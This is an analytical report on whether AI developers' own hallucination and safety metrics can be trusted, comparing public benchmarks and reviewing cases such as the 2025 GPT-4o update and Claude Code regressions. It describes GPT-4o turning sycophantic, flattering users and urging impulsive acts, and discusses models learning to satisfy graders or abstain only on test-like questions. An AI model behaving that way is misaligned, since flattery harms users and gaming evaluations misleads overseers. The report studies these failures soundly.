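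GPT-5.5's main advantage was its accuracy. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports index scores of 20 for GPT-5.5 and 26 for Opus 4.7. Together with the hallucination rates, these imply that GPT-5.5 got about 57% of questions right and 37% wrong, while Opus got about 46% right and 20% wrong. Which is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. If a right answer earns one point, GPT-5.5 comes out ahead only when a wrong answer loses less than about two thirds of a point. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, that corresponds to a user who wants an answer even when the model is only 40% sure. OpenAI's own position is more cautious. Kalai and colleagues cite the company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, under which admitting uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

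Finally, the commenter advised people to verify anything important, whether the rate is 30% or 70%. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't help determine which model makes more mistakes.

### What OpenAI's own tests showed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, probably the same test or a similar one. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. If "23%" means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%, and errors are randomly distributed among claims, GPT-5.5 must have made roughly a quarter more claims per answer.

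The direction of change differed even among OpenAI's own tests. In another of them, which used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that this is partly because personal details were removed from the conversations, which may have caused false positives that affected the two models differently. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls this explanation possible but does not accept it without further evidence.

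OpenAI's results on AA-Omniscience also look better when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions. Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong. GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate, 86%, but got about 37% of all questions wrong, a fall of about a quarter. Part of that fall may come from how the question writers filtered the set, since choosing questions that were hard for the models of 2025 put those models at a disadvantage. Still, the results of both OpenAI's own test and AA-Omniscience are consistent with a model that knew more than its predecessors but was no better at admitting what it didn't know.

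Artificial Analysis reported lower rates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-5.5. This suggests that later OpenAI models became somewhat more cautious, although the questions may have changed between the tests.

### Long conversations, with and without search

People mostly use chatbots for longer answers than AA-Omniscience requires. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The legal and medical questions make the test one of the closest public equivalents to OpenAI's high-stakes prompts. After each opening question, a language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

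To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three non-programming fields and checked up to five claims per answer. Their judge, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, searches the web and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For programming, the judge checks whole answers for invented software packages, functions or installation commands.

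The table shows some of the hallucination rates they found. The average combines claim-level rates for the first three fields with a response-level rate for programming.

| Field | GPT-5-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 46.9% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 87.3% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
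| Medical | 83.8% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 41.2% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 64.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2-thinking had an average rate 17% lower than GPT-5-thinking's and did better in all four fields. This is useful evidence that OpenAI's models were becoming more factual on questions the company hadn't written. But the comparison covers an earlier period than the 2026 claims, and the improvement is much smaller than the 60% OpenAI later reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

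The results also support the Hacker News commenter's point about search. Search cut the average rate by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking and by half for Opus 4.5, which reversed their ranking. But it didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking with legal questions, and both models still had high rates. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with invented or incorrect references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources may explain why Claude did better. GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Claude cited more encyclopedias.

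Settings mattered about as much as the choice of model. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. When models had to cite sources, rates tended to rise in later turns, partly because the models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In programming conversations, rates fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

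The judge is a possible weakness. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other at similar rates (93.5% and 92.5%), but the sample is small and comes from one field. The judge might also miss the same errors as the OpenAI models it grades. As with OpenAI's tests, a model can lower its rate by leaving out risky claims. Fan and colleagues argue that taking up to five claims from each answer makes models comparable, but this doesn't show what a model left out.

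### Short questions without search

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. At the time, GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half right. The test has since become too easy for models with web search. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong.

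*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrects many of these problems. Its researchers removed or rewrote questions with wrong answers, tried to balance the topics better, and improved the grader's instructions. They kept 1,000 questions and designed the test for models without search or other tools. Because the set is smaller, scores are less precise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the original.

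*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test based on subjects many users had shown interest in. The researchers kept only questions that were difficult for models and whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so a model has probably seen the information during training. This makes the test a reasonable measure of recall, but it can't show how well a model handles a recent change in the law or an obscure drug interaction.

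Short questions are easy to grade because there is a reference answer, but *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* acknowledges that better short answers may not mean better long ones. A model could learn to abstain when someone asks for a date and still make one up in a long biography. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on short questions than in long answers.

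### Questions about news and public life

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests what chatbots tell people about public affairs. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, sometimes after the charity had published a correction. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in total.

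The charity Full Fact then began asking leading chatbots the same questions every day, and its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks. Staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

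Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated figures as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some models also changed their answers from day to day, which a single run of a test would miss. Asking 22 questions about seventy times each still covers only 22 subjects, so the results are weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general.

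Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* tests chatbots on news topics using automated judges calibrated against experts. About 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate at 9%, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%.

### Why disagreement doesn't prove overfitting

ChatGPT's lead over Claude in that test is roughly the reverse of the result on AA-Omniscience. A third result, from *HalluWorld* (2026), falls in between. The paper checks what models say against a fully specified artificial world, so the correct answer is always known. On its hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same error rate, and OpenAI's older o3 did slightly better than both, with an error rate of 15.5%.

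| Test | What it counts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers among those not fully correct, without search | GPT-5.5: 86% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% |
| HalluHard | Mostly claims that the cited source doesn't support, without search | GPT-5.2-thinking: 54% | Claude Opus 4.5: 60% |
| HalluHard | The same, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking: 38% | Claude Opus 4.5: 30% |
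| HalluWorld, hardest tasks | Errors about an artificial world | GPT-5.5: 17% | Claude Opus 4.6: 18% |
| NewsBench | Answers with at least one error | ChatGPT: 9% | Claude: 41% |

These results could differ even without overfitting, because the tests involve different versions of the models and reward different abilities. AA-Omniscience mostly tests memory and the willingness to abstain, while HalluHard also tests whether a model reads and cites sources correctly. NewsBench counts answers that contain any error, which puts chatbots that write longer answers at a disadvantage. The tests also differ in difficulty. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models reached error rates of about 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics. The same family had error rates of 54% to 85% on HalluHard without search.

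A developer's test can therefore show a large improvement in something that an outside test doesn't measure. If OpenAI taught a model to read web pages more carefully, its error rate on ChatGPT conversations could fall by half while its AA-Omniscience score stayed the same. A model could also look better on both tests because it had learned to abstain more, even if it was no better at finding the right answer.

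### A comparison that could detect overfitting

Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. An outside tester would run the two models the developer compared, with the same reasoning and search settings, on new prompts of the same kind. The prompts should date from after the new model was final and shouldn't come only from the older model's failures. People or a grader from a different company would then check the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

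Suppose the developer reported 60% fewer errors. If the independent check also found a reduction of about 60%, overfitting would be an unlikely explanation for the gain. If it found only 30%, the developer could run its own grader on the new prompts to find out why. A 60% reduction on that test would suggest that the model had learned to satisfy the developer's grader, or that the grader happened to miss more of the new model's errors. A 30% reduction would suggest that the model had fitted the original prompts too closely, or that those prompts had been unrepresentative from the start.

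This wouldn't need an enormous test. If the old model made an error in 40% of its answers and the new one in 16%, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction with 500 prompts would be about 50% to 68%. That is precise enough to distinguish a 60% reduction from a 30% one. The published results should also include the number of claims per answer and the abstention rate.

Checking would be the main expense. At the $4 per answer that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cited, 1,000 answers would cost $4,000. Difficult subjects take much longer to check. The students who checked HalluHard's judge needed around ten hours for ten answers because they had to read the academic papers first. At that rate, 1,000 answers would take each checker about 1,000 hours. It would be cheaper to have people check a random sample, use the automated grader for the rest, and correct the results for the mistakes they find.

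The existing tests cover parts of this design. HalluHard has an outside grader and questions close to OpenAI's high-stakes prompts, so researchers could run GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol on it to check the August claim. They would need to replace the OpenAI judge model. They should also write new questions by the same method, because the originals were public for months before August. OpenAI's simulations of past conversations use realistic prompts, but the company runs the models and the grader itself.

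AA-Omniscience allows a direct check for leaked questions, because Artificial Analysis published some of the questions in 2025 and kept the rest private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' index scores on the public and private questions. It reported a correlation of 0.991, with public scores 0.2 points lower on average. If many developers had trained on the published questions, the public scores should have been higher. An average over 86 models could still hide a problem with one of them. Both sets also came from the same automated system, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar questions would do equally well on both.

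### When developers aim at an outside test

Developers have reasons to practise for AA-Omniscience. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added it to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which ranks models by overall ability, where it helped replace older tests that had become too easy. A better AA-Omniscience score could therefore raise a model's rank. In its launch post, Artificial Analysis (2025) also invites developers to try their models on the public questions, which gives them a convenient way to track progress.

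The index score of Google's models rose by 20 points within a few months. Gemini 3 Pro had an index of 13, and its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's 39%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. This implies that it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an index of 33 and a hallucination rate of about 50%, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, so it got about 55% right and 22% wrong. About 2 points of the gain came from more right answers and the other 18 from fewer wrong ones, mainly because the model abstained or gave a partial answer instead.

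We can't tell from the scores alone how Google achieved this. It may have trained the model to recognise what it doesn't know, which would help users in many situations. Or the model may have learned only to abstain on short expert questions when the instructions warn against guessing. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and showed that training can change this behaviour quickly.

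To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks very unlike AA-Omniscience. They might ask for long answers, leave out the warning about guessing, or mix questions about real but obscure works with questions about invented ones. If the newer model also made fewer unsupported claims on these tasks, the gain would probably be general.

Full Fact's benchmark is easier to target because the charity publishes its questions and model answers. This lets readers check its judgements, but a developer could correct its chatbot's answers to those 22 questions without improving anything else. Adding unannounced questions to later rounds would show whether that had happened.

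## Cases where in-house metrics misled or gave warning

Outside tests can cast doubt on a developer's scores, but they rarely show what went wrong inside the company. Developers sometimes explain what happened after a bad release. One of the most detailed of these accounts is about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

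The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering people or exploiting the quirks of those who rate answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

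### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

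For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The answers tie at 40%, and any higher share favors the flattering one, although neither signal has changed.

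The example also suggests why testing each change separately may miss a problem that the changes cause together. The update included changes to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. If two changes each gave user approval an extra 25% of the weight, the candid answer would still score higher with either change alone, but not with both.

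Before launch, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. None of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

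A New York Times investigation, republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, suggests that the warning was more specific. Four employees said users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that management approved the release to prioritise engagement.

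The two accounts may be compatible if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. The difference still matters because managers could more easily dismiss a vague feeling than a warning that named the problem. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, so the newspaper's account deserves some weight against the company's.

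### A poor reward and a missing test

OpenAI made two separate mistakes. It trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, a poor proxy because they measure whether someone liked an answer, not whether the answer was good for them. This helps explain why the model became sycophantic. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy, which helps explain why it released the model anyway. A decent test might well have caught the problem before launch, even with the same reward. A better reward alone might have made this update fine, but it would have left OpenAI no better prepared for the next one.

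The A/B tests should have been a safeguard because they used real people instead of a fixed set of prompts, but OpenAI's measures in such tests include the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on that measure whether or not its answers have improved. The same problem can occur when a developer trains and tests a model with the same grader. The other A/B measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also largely reflect what users like.

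In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people tire of flattery. But whether people come back each day is already a longer-term measure than a single click, and according to the Times, it also favoured HH.

OpenAI announced broader changes in its second post. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was imperfect and the A/B results looked good.

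After this, OpenAI planned to let hallucination scores block launches. Until then, it had used the tests "more to track overall progress" than to block launches. The change protects users better, but it also gives engineers a stronger reason to raise the scores before release, so a later improvement is somewhat weaker evidence that a model hallucinates less.

The experts' impressions were a better guide than the metrics in this case. This doesn't show that such impressions are usually more reliable, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

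### Declines that Anthropic's tests missed

Tests can miss a problem even when nobody has trained a model on a bad reward. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes several such problems in the company's coding tool in spring 2026. One began when Anthropic tried to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

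Anthropic tested the prompt instruction for several weeks, found no regressions, and released it on 16 April. After users complained that Claude had got worse, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. One of many tests may show a small drop by chance, but this drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation. The first tests may have accurately measured everything they covered but not covered the skill that got worse.

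In another case, Anthropic's tests detected a drop in intelligence but didn't show how much users would mind it. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence on most tasks and much shorter waits, which looked like a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later.

An average can also hide a problem that affects few answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs from August and September 2025. One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, at first about 0.8% of them. Even if the bug had ruined all of those answers, it would have lowered an average score by less than a point. That is smaller than the standard error on a test of 1,000 questions where a model gets 80% right, which is about 1.3 points. The bug later affected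 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which failed to detect the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive tests and said it would run some of them continuously on the systems that serve users.

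### A worse self-harm score without visible harm

In August 2026, OpenAI had the opposite problem when an internal test gave a warning that live use did not confirm. The test simulates long conversations in which another model plays a difficult user, and measures the share of the tested model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. An older, standard test checks only the final answer in a fixed conversation. The table shows OpenAI's self-harm scores as failure rates.

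| Model | Simulated conversations: messages that broke policy | Standard test: final answers that broke policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 8.9% | 6.8% |

Sol failed three times as often as the model it replaced on the simulated conversations, a statistically significant regression, but the two models performed about equally on the standard test. When OpenAI tried Sol with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed.

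One possible explanation is that the June update had fitted the simulation unusually well. OpenAI writes that these simulations "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance", so they seem to have guided development. If part of June's large gain came from learning how the simulated users behave, a new model could lose that part without becoming more dangerous to real people. But the June update also improved on the standard test, so its gain wasn't confined to the simulation.

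The experiment with real users might also have been too small. Suppose the old model gives a harmful answer about self-harm in one conversation in 100,000, and the new model triples that rate. With 100,000 conversations for each model, OpenAI would expect one harmful answer from the old model and three from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million each, it would expect 10 and 30, a difference unlikely to be chance. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its experiment. A third possibility is that safeguards around the model in ChatGPT stopped some of the bad answers before they reached users.

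As with GPT-4o, OpenAI let good results from live use outweigh a warning. It had a better reason this time, because the experiment tested for the harm itself and not just for signs that people liked the model. But if such harm is rare and the experiment was small, finding no increase is weak evidence of safety. Neither result settled whether Sol was less safe, and their disagreement was useful mainly because it gave OpenAI something specific to investigate.

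### Scores that changed after publication

An internal score can also be wrong simply because someone ran the test incorrectly. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because of a "misconfiguration", which it did not describe. The launch post from 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, had given a length-adjusted score of 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, and the corrected system card gives 64.7.

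The score changed by only 1.3 points, but readers mostly use such scores to compare models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, so the correction increased Astra's lead over it by almost half, from 2.9 points to 4.2. The case shows that a setup error can be large compared with the gain a company reports, and that 19 days can pass before the company publishes a correction. It is not evidence that OpenAI inflated the result, because the original error had apparently made Astra look worse.

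Astra's published hallucination rate changed much faster. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. The early copies listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an internal benchmark. About three hours after the first copy, the figures were 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

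Astra hallucinated 66% less than Sol by the first pair of rates and 79% less by the second. Both models' rates had fallen by two to three points. When a change in settings or grading removes a similar number of errors from both models, the percentage difference between them grows, because the better model had fewer errors to begin with. The headline percentage can therefore rise by 13 points even if neither model changes.

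An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the software around the model and the run, and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimates. Variation of that size is as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate, though it would hardly matter to a score of 80%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Without it, readers can't calculate how much of the variation is due to chance.

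At least one of the other changes was due to the model's settings. OpenAI had raised Sol's score on a test of recent software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because developers are still adjusting the model, its configuration and the grading in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score, which would have made both the HealthBench and hallucination revisions easier to interpret.

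### A hallucination test that gave bad news

Internal tests can show a new model doing worse than an older one. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, published nine days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI (2025) reported that both models hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the two published figures are shares of all questions, as they appear to be.

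| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It was less sure about o3, but noted that the model makes more claims overall, which leads to more correct answers and more wrong ones. The figures fit this explanation, since o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1 did, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It seems to have attempted many questions that o1 declined, and to have got most of them wrong. The change was smaller on SimpleQA, where wrong answers rose from 44% to 51% and correct ones from 47% to 49%.

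A bad result like this is easier to believe than a good one of the same size. If OpenAI had chosen among versions of o3 by their PersonQA scores, the chosen version would probably have looked better than it was, so the true increase in errors could be even larger. The main exception would be if OpenAI had tuned o1 but not o3 to PersonQA, which would have made o1's score too good. As far as Willison (2025) could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, so outsiders couldn't check this. He also wasn't sure that the result deserved the dozens of headlines about it.

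PersonQA may have remained informative partly because OpenAI's hallucination tests did not usually block launches at the time, which gave its engineers less reason to push for a better score. But the self-harm simulations had helped OpenAI improve its models, and they still showed a regression in August 2026. A test used to guide development can evidently still reveal a regression, at least a large one.

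### Failures that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often internal metrics mislead, because the failures that become public are mostly ones that users notice. People could see within days that GPT-4o was flattering them, and programmers complained when Claude Code got worse. An exaggerated improvement is much harder to spot. If a company reported 60% fewer hallucinations and the true reduction was 30%, users would still have a better model than before, so they would have little reason to complain and the company would have no bad release to account for.

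Developers also decide which failures to describe. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, but made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the bugs. Forlini notes that Meta at first denied reports that it had inflated its Llama 4 scores. A company that publishes several post-mortems may therefore have more failures than its rivals or just be more open about them.

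Counting launches doesn't give a reliable rate either. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year. It withdrew the April update, but the others may have had the same problem. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy issues.

To estimate how often its tests fail, a developer would have to record its predictions before every launch and publish how each one turned out, including the accurate ones. OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-5.4 came close to this but did not cover ordinary factual errors.
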